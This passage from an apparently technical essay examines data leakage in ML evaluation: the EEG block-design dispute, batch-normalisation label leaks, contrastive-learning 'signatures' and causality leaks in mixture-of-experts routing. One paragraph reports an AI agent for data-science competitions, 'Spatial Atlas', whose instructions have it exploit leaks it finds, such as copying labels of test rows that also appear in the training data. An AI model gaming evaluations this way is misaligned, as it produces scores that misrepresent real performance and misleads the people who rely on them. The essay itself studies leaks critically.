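Known leaks come mostly from places where people looked for them, so they can't show how common leaks are. Sculley and colleagues give examples but no rate. But they stress that the data was prepared by competent, careful teams who often knew that entrants would look for weaknesses. Researchers who don't expect such scrutiny have less reason to check file timestamps or row order.

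The lack of a reported leak is therefore much weaker evidence that a dataset is clean if the dataset is an ordinary one than if it was used in a competition. Suppose that one dataset in ten has a leak, that competitions expose 90% of leaks, and that ordinary use exposes 5%. If nobody has reported a leak, the chance that one exists falls from 10% to about 1% for a competition dataset, but only to about 9.5% for an ordinary one. The real rates are unknown, but the contrast holds whenever competitions expose a much larger share of leaks than ordinary use does.

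Competitions create some of their own leaks, because organisers inject signals, replace identifiers and delete answers, leaving traces that a hospital's original records would not contain. But leaks can also arise when researchers assemble datasets from several sources and export them in batches, as the mammography archives show. Rosset and colleagues say that in their experience, leaks are also a problem in many of the trial projects in which companies test a model on historical data.

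Models can also exploit a leak that nobody has looked for. In the 2008 pneumonia contest, where blank fields revealed deleted diagnoses, Rosset and colleagues estimated that the leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, higher than the runner-up's 0.83. Their winning entry scored 0.88 and included a feature designed to capture the leak. When they removed that feature, their automatic feature-building software still reached 0.88, presumably because it had found the same leak.

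Some direct evidence comes from datasets that were not part of a competition. *Lost in Translation*, a position paper on network intrusion detection research, reviews a few datasets posted openly on Kaggle and finds severe, easily demonstrated problems. The sample is small, and the problems include poor records of where the data came from as well as side channels.

Automated searches could give other datasets some of the scrutiny that competition data receives. *Spatial Atlas* (2026) describes an AI agent for data-science competitions whose instructions require four checks for leaks before it trains a model. The agent is meant to exploit the leaks it finds. For example, if more than half of the test rows also appear in the training data, it should copy their labels. Three of the checks cover overlap between training and test data, and the fourth covers the order of events in time. They could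 easily miss a shared seed or a difference in numerical precision.

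## Brain recordings collected one class at a time

In brain recordings, the order of the records can leak the label through the content itself, rather than through metadata such as a row number or timestamp, as in the competition datasets. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signal drifts slowly for reasons unrelated to what the person is looking at, such as changes in the electrical potential of the skin, so two samples taken a second apart are usually more alike than two taken ten minutes apart. If researchers record all the examples of one class together, a model can use the drift to identify the class.

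### A claimed accuracy of 83%

In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato and colleagues trained a neural network to identify from EEG the kind of object a person was looking at. Six people each viewed 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes, such as pizzas, grand pianos and giant pandas. Most of the same team later described the procedure in more detail in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). Each photograph appeared for half a second, and all 50 photographs of a class appeared consecutively in a 25-second block. The screen then went blank for ten seconds before the next class. Participants could rest after every ten classes. Each person saw each class in only one block.

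The network classified 82.9% of the test recordings correctly, while chance accuracy was 2.5%. The best earlier result the team cited was 29%, with only 12 classes.

The team used 80% of the photographs for training and kept the rest for validation and testing. No test photograph appeared in the training data, but the training and test recordings came from the same blocks. On average, 40 of the 50 photographs in a block were training examples. If the split was random, about 96% of test photographs were shown immediately before or after a training photograph of the same class.

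Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, describe the problem as a clock encoded in the EEG signal. If the class depends on the time, a model that can infer the time from the signal can also infer the class. In an unbroken recording with 25-second blocks and ten-second gaps, a clock that is always accurate to within five seconds would always identify the right block, and so the right class. If the photographs came in random order, even a perfect clock would identify the right class only 2.5% of the time.

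The time of recording is the procedural metadata here, and the drift carries it into the content.

### Random order and arbitrary labels

A group at Purdue University challenged the 2017 result in a preprint, *Training on the test set?* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2018), and then in a longer published version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. In the preprint, they accused the original team of "surreptitiously training on the test set". In the published version, they dropped that phrase and said that the models had classified arbitrary temporal artifacts. The new wording is more accurate because no test recording was in the training data, so a search for duplicates would have found nothing.

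In one test on the original data, Li and colleagues gave their classifiers a single millisecond of EEG, one number from each of 128 electrodes, taken at a random moment while a photograph was on the screen. The original network still reached 92.9%, and a support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler classifier, reached 90.3%. Recognising an object takes the brain hundreds of milliseconds, so one random instant should contain little information about the object, but a slow drift in the signal is present at every instant.

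The 2017 paper described a filter that would have removed frequencies below 14 Hz, including the drift, but its authors told Li and colleagues that they had not applied it. When Li and colleagues applied it, the original network's accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4%. That is still 13 times chance, so either the network had also learned something about the objects or the filter did not fully remove the leak.

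To test whether classifiers were detecting the class of the image or the time of the recording, Li and colleagues recorded six new people looking at the same photographs, once in blocks by class and once in random order. They also relabelled the random-order recordings by block, giving all 50 photographs in the first block the label 1, all those in the second the label 2, and so on. Because each of these blocks contained a mixture of objects, the new labels carried no information about the image, and a classifier could learn to predict them only by detecting when each recording was made.

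*Confounds in the Data*, by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, gives the results for each person. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the six people for the SVM and for a small convolutional neural network (CNN) that the Purdue group designed. Chance accuracy is 2.5% throughout.

| Order of photographs | Labels | SVM, unfiltered | CNN, unfiltered | SVM, filtered | CNN, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
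| By class | Object | 99.9–100% | 72–99.5% | 3–9% | 38–71% |
| Random | Object | 2.5–3.6% | 2.2–3.6% | 2.2–3.1% | 2.1–2.9% |
| Random | Block number | 99.8–100% | 94.5–100% | 2.5–11% | 19–84% |

Neither classifier could recognise the objects when they were shown in random order. When the labels were block numbers, both did about as well as they had on the original design, so in these recordings the time alone was enough to produce the whole result.

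The filtered columns show that filtering is not a reliable remedy. In Ahmed and colleagues' own figures, the CNN still scores above chance on the block recordings after filtering, although they write that every classifier falls to chance. The CNN also identified the arbitrary blocks with up to 84% accuracy after filtering. A filter removes slow waves, but the strength of the faster waves can also change slowly over a session, and a model can infer the time from that change.

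Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on data from five of the original participants and tested them on data from the sixth, and accuracy fell to chance. They count this as evidence of the leak, but it is weaker evidence than the block-number test. EEG varies a lot between people, so a classifier that had learned real responses to objects might also fail on someone new.

The 2017 paper also claimed that features derived from brain activity could be used to build a computer-vision system. Li and colleagues replaced these features with random numbers, arranged so that images of the same class got similar ones. The resulting system classified photographs from a different collection with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.9% for the standard image features alone. The method needed only the class labels, and any numbers that encoded them would work.

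### A second recording in the same order

One apparent solution is to record every class twice and test the model only on the second recording, so that training and test examples never come from the same block. According to Ahmed and colleagues, another research team did this but showed the classes in the same order both times.

The Purdue group tested the idea on five people, training on one recording and testing on the other. Without filtering, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each test example according to the most similar training examples, scored between 2.5% and 42.3%. These scores were far below those it achieved within a single recording, but they were well above chance for four of the five people.

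One of the five also made a third recording with the classes in a different order. The nearest-neighbour classifier scored 32.9% between the two recordings that shared an order, but only 6.7% and 6.3% when the order differed. The SVM fell from 27.7% to 3.3% and 2.7%. Changing the order should not have mattered so much if the classifiers had recognised responses to objects. More likely, the drift follows a similar course each time, so the signal ten minutes into one recording resembles the signal ten minutes into the next, whichever classes are shown.

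The comparison between orders used recordings from only one person, all made in a single sitting without removing the electrode cap. Recordings made on different days might share less drift. Testing on a separate recording is still unsafe, because the test set may not be as independent as it looks.

### 40,000 photographs in random order

The random-order recordings had only 50 examples per class, which might have been too few to learn from. Ahmed and colleagues therefore collected 20 times as many from one man, who viewed 1,000 photographs of each of 40 classes over ten sessions of about six hours. They divided the photographs into 100 runs of 400, each with ten photographs from every class in shuffled order, so that neither the session nor the run could indicate the class.

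They also slowed the presentation to two seconds per photograph, followed by a second of blank screen, because the participant had found the original pace tedious in a pilot run. The averaged signal showed a clear response when the images appeared in all 100 runs, which suggests that he was looking at them.

Of eight classifiers, three beat chance:

| Classifier | Accuracy on 40 classes |
|---|---|
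| EEGNet | 7.0% |
| Purdue group's CNN | 5.1% |
| SVM | 5.0% |
| Spampinato and colleagues' 2017 network | 2.2% |
| EEG-ChannelNet, the same team's later network | 2.5% |

More data would probably not have helped these classifiers much, since EEGNet had already reached 7.4% with half the recordings. Removing recordings disturbed by movement or muscle tension raised its score only to 7.3%.

EEG therefore contains some information about which object a person sees, but the best classifier extracted far less than the 2017 result had implied. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the task is infeasible with standard methods. Their data support this for one person, one type of equipment and the classifiers of 2021, but a better classifier might extract more.

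### The original group's reply

Palazzo and colleagues accept that slow drift inflated the 2017 result, because the team had mistakenly used unfiltered data, but they deny that drift explains the whole result. After filtering, EEG-ChannelNet still reached 48.8% on the original recordings, using only frequencies from 55 to 95 Hz. They argue that such fast activity is unlikely to carry a slow drift, although its strength can also drift.

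They also argue that correlations in EEG last a few seconds, not minutes. Even correlations that short would be long enough to reveal the class, because in the original design a test photograph usually came half a second before or after a training photograph of the same class.

Palazzo and colleagues have a stronger objection to how the Purdue group collected its data. They think the Purdue participants stopped paying attention, which would leave little in the signal except drift. These participants watched for more than 23 minutes at a stretch, and Li and colleagues report neither breaks within a recording nor eye tracking. The original participants worked in sessions of about four minutes with rests in between, and an eye tracker monitored whether they were looking at the screen.

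Palazzo and colleagues ran two tests to measure the drift in their own laboratory. In the first, they used their trained models to classify EEG from the ten-second gaps between the original blocks. If drift dominated the signal, the models should have assigned each gap to the class just before or just after it. They did so in 3.8% to 9.1% of cases, where chance was 5%. This counts against a strong drift that continues regardless of what is on the screen. It is less informative about the EEG recorded while photographs were shown, because the models had never been trained on EEG recorded during a blank screen and might not have recognised the drift there.

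In the second test, they repeated the random-order experiment with six people in sessions of about 11 minutes. With block numbers as labels, accuracy was at most 9 percentage points above chance. They contrast this with the Purdue group's figure of about 50 points.

The two figures are not directly comparable. Palazzo and colleagues pooled the recordings of all six people and used different classifiers and filters, while the Purdue group analysed each person separately. But Palazzo and colleagues also report results with the same filter as the Purdue group, including some from their own version of its CNN:

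| Laboratory and classifier | Recordings | By class, object labels | Random order, block numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CNN | Each person separately | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, CNN | Each person separately | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, CNN | Pooled | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, EEG-ChannelNet | Pooled | 40.5% | 15.8% |

The first two rows are the closest comparison. The inflation is about 17 points above chance in one laboratory and 51 in the other. With pooled recordings and this filter, it is still 13 points, more than the 9 that Palazzo and colleagues emphasise. But they are right that the leak was much smaller in their data and that the Purdue figures cannot be applied directly to the original experiment.

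Palazzo and colleagues attribute the difference to session length. They point out that the inflation grows from 4 points in 4-minute sessions to 17 in 11-minute sessions and 50 in 23-minute sessions. But the first figure comes from blank screens and the last from another laboratory with different equipment, so session length is not the only thing that changed.

### What remains of the 50%

In the last row of the table, EEG-ChannelNet scores about 25 points higher on objects than on block numbers. This gap may not reflect real recognition of objects, because the block-number score comes from the random-order experiment, which had only half as many recordings per person to learn from. Having less data would lower that score even if the drift were equally strong.

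The result hardest to reconcile with real recognition comes from Palazzo and colleagues' own laboratory. When they used the correct object labels on their random-order recordings, all four models scored at chance, between 2.1% and 3.0%. Object recognition disappeared even though their sessions were shorter than the Purdue group's and the drift was weaker.

Palazzo and colleagues argue that random order suppresses the response. They say that when photographs are half a second apart, the brain has no time to finish processing one before the next appears, and that people who see 50 dogs in a row are bound to think about dogs. This is plausible, and the 40,000-photograph study answers it only partly. That study left a second between photographs and still reached only 7%, but the gap was always the same length, and Palazzo and colleagues recommend varying it.

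If they are right, part of the 50% reflects a state of mind that builds up while someone looks at one kind of object. The accuracy would then be genuine in a narrow sense, but it would still depend on showing the objects in blocks. A device meant to recognise what people see in daily life could not rely on objects appearing that way.

The original recordings cannot show how much of the 50% is drift, because each person saw each class in one block, and no new split of the data can separate class from time for that person. A better test would keep the original group's short sessions, rests and eye tracking, but show every class twice in different orders, then train on one recording and test on the other. Neither side has reported such an experiment. Palazzo and colleagues say that both sides' studies are small and that the findings need further examination.

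By 2021, Ahmed and colleagues had listed 21 later works that used the 2017 recordings. Several were by the original group, and some reported even higher accuracy.

### Averaged recordings

Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023) continued the exchange in *Still an Ineffective Method With Supertrials/ERPs*. They averaged several recordings of the same class from the random-order data before classification. Averaging 20 recordings reduces random noise by a factor of about 4.5 and keeps whatever the recordings have in common. They built the training and test averages from separate recordings.

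When recordings were averaged in groups of 20, EEGNet's accuracy on the 40,000-photograph data rose from 7.0% to 17.5%, while EEG-ChannelNet stayed at chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the 17.5% the highest figure they know of for 40 classes of such photographs. It is not comparable with the 2017 claim, which was about recognising an object from a single half-second recording.

Some classifiers also beat chance on averages from the earlier six-person recordings. Bharadwaj and colleagues say this refutes the claim that those participants were too inattentive for the data to contain any information about the objects. It does, but the participants could still have paid less attention than those in the original experiment, which could have weakened their responses.

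Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024) replied in *Rebuttal to 'Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning''* that the evaluation was "ineffective and unfair" and that the claims had no basis in the cognitive neuroscience literature.

### Repeated images

Random order does not remove every leak from this kind of experiment. Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, examined a dataset from Stanford University in which ten people saw the same 72 images, from six classes, 72 times each. If some responses to an image are in the training data and others are in the test data, a model can learn to recognise that image without learning what the images in its class have in common.

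Of the 19 papers that used the dataset for this purpose, 18 appeared to split it this way. Kilgallen and colleagues tested each model on new responses to images used in training and on responses to images left out of training. They estimate that the published models' accuracy was too high by 4.5% to 7.4%, with the largest overestimates for the most accurate models. As a control much like the block numbers, they also assigned the images to made-up categories with nothing in common. The models appeared to decode those categories too.

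The inflation is far smaller than in the block-design data. Unlike the block-design leak, it can be fixed without new recordings by keeping all responses to an image on the same side of the split. Kilgallen and colleagues warn that other widely used datasets, including THINGS-EEG, THINGS-EEG2 and Alljoined1, also repeat images and need the same precaution.

Siskind co-wrote all the critical papers discussed here, so the case against the block-design results comes largely from one research group. The main exception is the chance-level result with random order and correct labels, which the original group also found.

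## Training batches that pass labels between examples

In the EEG experiments, recordings made close together resembled each other because the signal drifted. Training software can also link unrelated examples by processing them together. A batch is a group of training examples, often a few dozen to a few thousand, that a model processes before the software adjusts the model's parameters. Most parts of a neural network process each example independently of the others in its batch. Two exceptions are batch normalisation, which is common in image models, and a method that some large language models use to divide up work.

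### Batch normalisation

A neural network turns an image into a long list of numbers called features, and each layer computes new features from the previous ones. Batch normalisation rescales each feature so that its values across the batch have an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, give the formula as

*y* = (*x* − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

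where *x* is the feature's value for one image, μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance across the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a feature has the value 6 for one image and the values 2, 4 and 4 for the other three images in its batch. The mean is 4 and the variance is 2, so the first image's output is (6 − 4)/√2, or about 1.41. If the other three images had the values 8, 8 and 10, the mean would be 8 and the variance would still be 2, so the next layer would receive about −1.41 for the same image.

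A model in use often has to handle one image at a time, with no batch to average over. Practitioners therefore usually estimate the mean and variance over the whole training set and keep them fixed. An image's output then depends on that image alone, so the model can no longer use any information it had learned to draw from the rest of the batch.

If the batches are random samples from a large dataset, this rarely matters, because the other images carry almost no information about any one image's label. Wu and Johnson say that batch normalisation performs remarkably well in this case. Problems arise when batches are structured. In *Batch Renormalization*, Ioffe (2017) had already observed that the method works less well when batches are small or their examples are not independent, and suspected that its dependence on the whole batch was the cause.

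### Batches with a pattern

Wu and Johnson repeated an earlier experiment that makes the leak easy to see. They trained a classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Every batch of 32 contained two images from each of 16 classes, so each image shared its label with exactly one other. In random batches of 32, about 3% of images would share a label with another image in the batch.

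In tests, the classifier predicted well when the batches had the same pattern as in training and it normalised each batch with that batch's mean and variance. It did badly on random batches, and also when the mean and variance were fixed. The random batches are the most useful comparison because the classifier normalised them as it had in training and only the pattern was missing. It must therefore have relied on the pattern.

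The remedy was to normalise over groups of 16 images from 16 different classes, which put partners in different groups. These groups are similar to random ones, since about 89% of random groups of 16 would also contain no repeated class.

Hajaj and Gillies (2018), in *Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure*, looked more closely at how a network uses such a pattern. Their batches contained exactly one image from each class. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and three random selections of classes from ImageNet. The table gives the share of test images that the network got wrong:

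| Dataset | Random training batches, images tested singly | One-per-class training batches, images tested singly | One-per-class batches in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.89% | 3.90% | 0.69% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 5.97% | 5.90% | 1.10% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 7.30% | 7.34% | 3.32% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 10.10% | 10.14% | 6.74% |

The network had learned to classify images by elimination. In a batch of ten images that it recognised confidently, Hajaj and Gillies replaced each image in turn with one that the network normally got wrong. Each time, the network assigned the substituted image to whichever class was now missing. A substitute that the network recognised confidently kept its correct label throughout. When the batch contained two doubtful images, the network restricted both to the two missing classes. Elimination gets harder as the number of classes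 grows, which fits the smaller gains in the lower rows.

Deliberately building test batches with one example of each class requires knowing the labels, and Hajaj and Gillies do not present the 0.69% as a real result. But someone could get that figure by accident if the training and test files both cycled through the ten classes in order, and they used unshuffled batches of ten and forgot to switch the network to fixed statistics for the test.

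The harm to the model differed between the two experiments. Training on one-per-class batches made no difference when Hajaj and Gillies tested images singly, whereas Wu and Johnson's classifier failed without its pairs. Perhaps elimination works only if the network can recognise most images from their content, so it still has to learn the content. A pair may instead let the network combine evidence from two images when the evidence in each is too weak on its own. Neither paper tests these explanations, and the datasets and batch sizes also differed.

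### Regions of the same photograph

Batches can have a pattern that nobody designed. Mask R-CNN, which finds objects in photographs, first proposes regions that may contain an object. Its second stage, the head, classifies each region and traces the object's outline. Developers usually spread the training over several processors, and each processor normalises only its own share of the batch. If each processor receives one photograph, the head normalises regions from the same scene together. Many of these regions cover the same object or related ones, so they carry information about each other's labels.

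Wu and Johnson trained the head in several ways. They measured its detection accuracy by average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the objects without raising false alarms:

| Normalisation in the head | Photographs per processor in training | Mean and variance in the test | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate on each processor | 1 | Fixed | 30.7 |
| Separate on each processor | 2 | Fixed | 40.1 |
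| Separate on each processor | 2 | From the test batch | 41.3 |
| Separate, with regions shuffled | 1 | Fixed | 41.7 |
| Separate, with regions shuffled | 2 | Fixed | 41.6 |
| Across all processors together | – | Fixed | 41.7 |
| None | 2 | – | 41.1 |

In the shuffled versions, the software sent each region's features to a random processor before the head and returned the predictions to the right photograph. Shuffling added no data and changed no labels, yet it raised the score by 11 points when each processor had one photograph. A developer who saw only the first and last rows would have concluded that batch normalisation was bad for this task, when the problem was how the software had grouped the regions.

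Wu and Johnson attribute the low score to leaked information. The evidence is less direct than in the experiment with pairs, because a mean taken from one photograph is also a poor estimate of the mean over all photographs. A head trained with the first mean and tested with the second could do badly even if the regions revealed nothing about each other's labels. Shuffling fixes both problems. Using the test batch's own statistics raised the score from 40.1 to 41.3, which fits either explanation. The grouping therefore accounts for the 11-point loss, but the leak's share of it is unknown.

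They warn that the same problem could arise with video frames from a single clip or with the successive experiences of a program that learns by trial and error.

### Matching two crops of a photograph

Contrastive learning, a way to train an image model without human labels, can leak the answer even when the batches are random. The software takes two random crops from the same photograph, a query and its key. The model has to pick out that key from among many keys that come from other photographs, so the label is which key matches. Researchers hope that a model that learns to find the match will also learn to recognise what is in the picture.

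He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, introduced a version of this called MoCo. It converts the query and the keys into lists of numbers, *q* and *k*, and minimises the loss

−log [ exp(*q*·*k*₊/τ) / Σ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/τ) ]

where *k*₊ is the matching key, the sum runs over all the keys, and τ is a constant. The product *q*·*k* measures similarity, so the loss is low when the query resembles its own key more than any other.

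For ImageNet, He and colleagues split each batch of 256 photographs across eight processors, with 32 on each. Without a precaution, the same processor would normalise a query and its matching key alongside crops of the same 31 other photographs, giving the two very similar batch means and variances. The non-matching keys came from a queue of earlier batches, so their means and variances would differ. The model could ignore what the photographs showed and find the match from the trace of these statistics, which He and colleagues call a "signature".

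When MoCo was trained without the precaution, its matching accuracy quickly rose above 99.9%, but its accuracy on a separate test of whether the learned features could distinguish ImageNet's classes soon began to fall.

Shuffling the keys cured the problem. The software puts the batch of keys in random order before distributing it among the processors, and restores the order afterwards. It leaves the queries in their original order. A query and its key are then normalised in different groups of 32, which on average have only about five photographs in common.

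He and colleagues did not measure the signature itself, but another of their comparisons supports the explanation. The problem did not appear in a variant that takes every key, including the matching one, from earlier batches, so that a query and its matching key never share a batch. Other teams have avoided the leak by normalising across all processors together or by normalising each image separately.

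The leak arose because the query and its answer went through the same batch. Shuffling the dataset would not have prevented this, since the photographs were already in random order.

### Few-shot tests and the rest of the test batch

A few-shot test measures how well a model learns new classes from a handful of labelled examples. In a typical task, the model sees one labelled image from each of five new classes and then classifies a set of unlabelled test images. Many methods normalise these test images with the mean and variance of the whole set, so each prediction depends on the other test images. Such methods are called transductive.

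Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *TaskNorm*, measured how much this matters with MAML, a popular few-shot method. They gave the same trained model all the test images at once, one image at a time, or one class at a time. They compared it with their own technique, TaskNorm, which takes its statistics only from the labelled examples and the single image to be classified. Omniglot contains handwritten characters and miniImageNet contains photographs:

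| Task | Chance | All test images together | One image at a time | One class at a time | TaskNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5 classes, 1 example each | 20% | 98.4% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 94.4% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples each | 5% | 96.6% | 5.5% | 14.5% | 96.3% |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example each | 20% | 45.5% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 42.4% |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 5 examples each | 20% | 59.7% | 30.3% | 27.2% | 58.7% |

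The fall from 98.4% to 21.6% shows that the model cannot work without a batch like the ones it trained on, so the 77-point difference does not measure how much accuracy came from leaked information. When all the images in a batch belong to one class, for instance, subtracting the mean may remove the features that identify the class. The comparison with TaskNorm gives a better estimate of how much the other test images add to accuracy, which is between 0.3 and 4 percentage points here. Switching to fixed statistics does not solve the problem for MAML, since that left it at chance in all four tasks.

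Whether this counts as cheating depends on how people will use the model. A laboratory that photographs a thousand samples and classifies them overnight can legitimately use the batch's statistics. Wu and Johnson cite work in which such statistics made models more robust to corrupted images. A phone app that identifies one plant at a time has no batch, so a transductive score would be of little use to its developers.

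Bronskill and colleagues object that papers rarely mention the transductive setting, although it gives some methods more information than others. They argue that researchers must label such methods as transductive, but they do not object to the methods themselves.

Declaring a method transductive may not be enough if the test set has equal numbers of every class. The organisers can arrange that balance only because they know the labels, and Hajaj and Gillies showed that a network can learn to exploit it. Users who photograph whatever they find will not supply balanced batches. The paper should therefore also report the class proportions in its test batches and show how the results vary when those proportions change.

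The advantage may disappear when tasks are more varied. On Meta-Dataset, a harder test that draws on 13 image collections and varies the number of classes and examples, TaskNorm had a better average rank than transductive normalisation with both methods Bronskill and colleagues tried. They suspect the larger sets of labelled examples and the uneven classes were responsible.

### Language models that let experts choose

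A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so the label at each position is the next token. During training, the model receives a whole text at once, so every label is also in the input, one position later. The model must therefore compute each position's output without using any later token, a requirement engineers call causality.

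Mixture-of-experts models can violate it. Some of their layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores how well each token suits each expert. Only a few experts process each token, which saves computation. Usually, each token goes to the experts that score highest for it, a method called token choice. This can overload some experts and leave others almost idle.

Expert choice reverses the selection by having each expert take a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens in the batch, so all the experts have the same load. But a later token that scores higher can push out an earlier one.

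Suppose an expert takes the two highest-scoring tokens from a four-word text that begins "the cat sat", and these three words score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6. If the fourth word scores 0.3, the expert takes "cat" and "sat". If it scores 0.8, the expert takes "cat" and the fourth word instead of "sat". The model has to predict the fourth word from its output at "sat", but that output depends on what the fourth word is. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) reports the same kind of leak in models where the "experts" are repeated passes through one block of layers.

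### How much the routing could reveal

In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) calculated how much information the routing could carry. The team, mostly from the AI company DeepSeek, was proposing an alternative to expert choice.

Suppose there are *T* tokens and *N* experts, and each token goes to *K* experts on average. Each expert then receives a fraction *R* = *K*/*N* of the tokens. The calculation has four steps.

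1. One expert can choose its *RT* tokens in C(*T*, *RT*) ways, the number of ways to pick *RT* items from *T*.
2. *N* experts can choose in C(*T*, *RT*)ᴺ ways. The pattern of choices can therefore carry *N* log₂ C(*T*, *RT*) bits in total, or (*N*/*T*) log₂ C(*T*, *RT*) bits per token.
3. C(*T*, *RT*) is a product of *RT* fractions, each at least *T*/*RT* = 1/*R* and so greater than (1 − *R*)/*R*. The whole product is therefore greater than ((1 − *R*)/*R*) to the power *RT*.
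4. Substituting this gives more than (*N*/*T*) × *RT* × log₂((1 − *R*)/*R*) bits per token. Since *NR* = *K*, this equals *K* log₂((1 − *R*)/*R*).

In Wang and colleagues' example, each token goes to two of 16 experts, so *K* = 2 and *R* = 1/8. One layer can carry more than 2 × log₂ 7, or about 5.6 bits per token, and nine layers can carry about 50 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15 bits. The estimate is conservative, because the exact count in the second step approaches 8.7 bits per layer for a long text, or 78 bits for nine layers.

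This is the leak's capacity, and a model may use very little of it. The calculation counts every possible pattern of choices, as if routing could be used entirely to pass information. In practice the routing also has to send tokens to suitable experts, so most of the pattern reflects the tokens' own content. To exploit the leak, the model would have to learn scores that let each token affect its predecessor's route in a recognisable way.

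The formula also omits *T*, so it gives the same capacity whether an expert chooses from 500 tokens or 500,000. In the larger pool, however, a single token will hardly ever affect whether the expert selects the token before it.

### Whether models use the leak

Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the pool. They trained a model with two billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and let the experts choose from pools of 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, equal to a quarter of a training text, one text or four texts.

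With pools of 512, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, was abnormally low, by about 10%. The team then shuffled tokens across pools before the experts made their choices, so that a token no longer competed mainly with its neighbours. The apparent improvement went away, although in one place the team describes it as "mitigated" rather than eliminated. A real improvement from smaller pools should have persisted more, because shuffling didn't change the pools' size.

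Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, measured the effect differently. They trained models with expert choice and then evaluated them with a fixed cut-off score for each expert, so that later tokens could not affect earlier ones:

| Tokens in each pool | Loss in training | Loss without later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.874 | 2.910 |
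| 8,000 | 2.844 | 2.845 |
| 64,000 | 2.836 | 2.841 |
| 512,000 | 2.840 | 2.843 |

The loss rose by 0.036 for the smallest pool and by at most 0.005 for the others. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger rise to an unreliable cut-off rather than to the loss of leaked information. With a small pool, the cut-off varies from one batch to the next, so a model trained that way performs poorly with a fixed one. The smallest pool also had the highest training loss, which supports their explanation, since a leak would be expected to make that loss abnormally low. Wang and colleagues saw no abnormal drop with pools of 2,048 either. On this evidence, the leak becomes serious only when the pool is a fraction of a single text.

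The advantage of expert choice over token choice is not just an effect of the leak. Even without later tokens, Sun and colleagues' expert-choice model trained with pools of 512,000 had a loss of 2.843, compared with 2.892 to 2.898 for three versions of token choice. Wang and colleagues left expert choice out of their main comparison because of the leak, which they call "fatal", but Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this is too strong for large pools.

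### How model designs in 2026 avoid it

Most designs avoid the problem by keeping token choice, which *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes as the dominant setting. They then need another way to balance the load. Wang and colleagues add a bias to each expert's score when a token selects its experts. After each batch, the software lowers the bias of experts that received too many tokens and raises the bias of those that received too few:

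*b*ᵢ ← *b*ᵢ + *u* × sign(average load − load of expert *i*)

where *u* is a small step such as 0.001. The timing is important. A bias based on the current text would depend on tokens that the model has yet to predict, so the team uses only earlier batches. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) follows the same rule, with the bias from the end of one training step steering the next.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's model series of that name, describes combining this bias with a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a text. The penalty depends on the whole text, including later tokens, but it does not break causality because it changes the model's parameters only after the predictions and does not affect where the current tokens go. In the first few layers, the model chooses each token's experts by a fixed rule based only on that token's identity, so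 other tokens cannot influence the choice.

Tokens can still compete under token choice if each expert has a limited capacity. When an expert is full, the software must drop some of its tokens or send them elsewhere. If it keeps the highest-scoring tokens, a later token can displace an earlier one. "Dropless" routing removes the limit, and PyTorch's *MetaShuffling Accelerating Llama 4 MoE Inference* describes Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick as using it. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) found a small but consistent gain from dropless routing in a study of more than 2,000 training runs, so removing this competition doesn't necessarily make a model worse.

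Expert choice can spend more computation on some tokens than on others, and other researchers want to keep this advantage. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) looks for a way to do this within token choice. Sun and colleagues turned the fixed cut-off from their evaluation into a training method. Each expert accepts any token whose score exceeds a running average of past cut-offs, so the current batch does not affect its own routing. The loss was 2.844, almost the same as for expert choice with the largest pools. The experts' loads are no longer exactly equal. The cut-offs also take several thousand steps to settle, so the team used ordinary expert choice for the first 4,000 steps.

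A sound design can still leak if the code has a mistake. In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested language models by changing only the last token of a text and checking whether earlier outputs changed. Earlier outputs did change when they ran the released code for Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, which process text in chunks. An error in the step that passes information between chunks let later tokens affect earlier outputs, and correcting it removed the leak. The leak appeared only in texts longer than one chunk, which is 256 tokens for Zamba2 and 128 for Nemotron-H, so the team's usual 48-token test would have missed it. The developers may have used different code for training, so the models may not have been trained with the leak.

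## Benchmarks that mark the right answer by its place in a list

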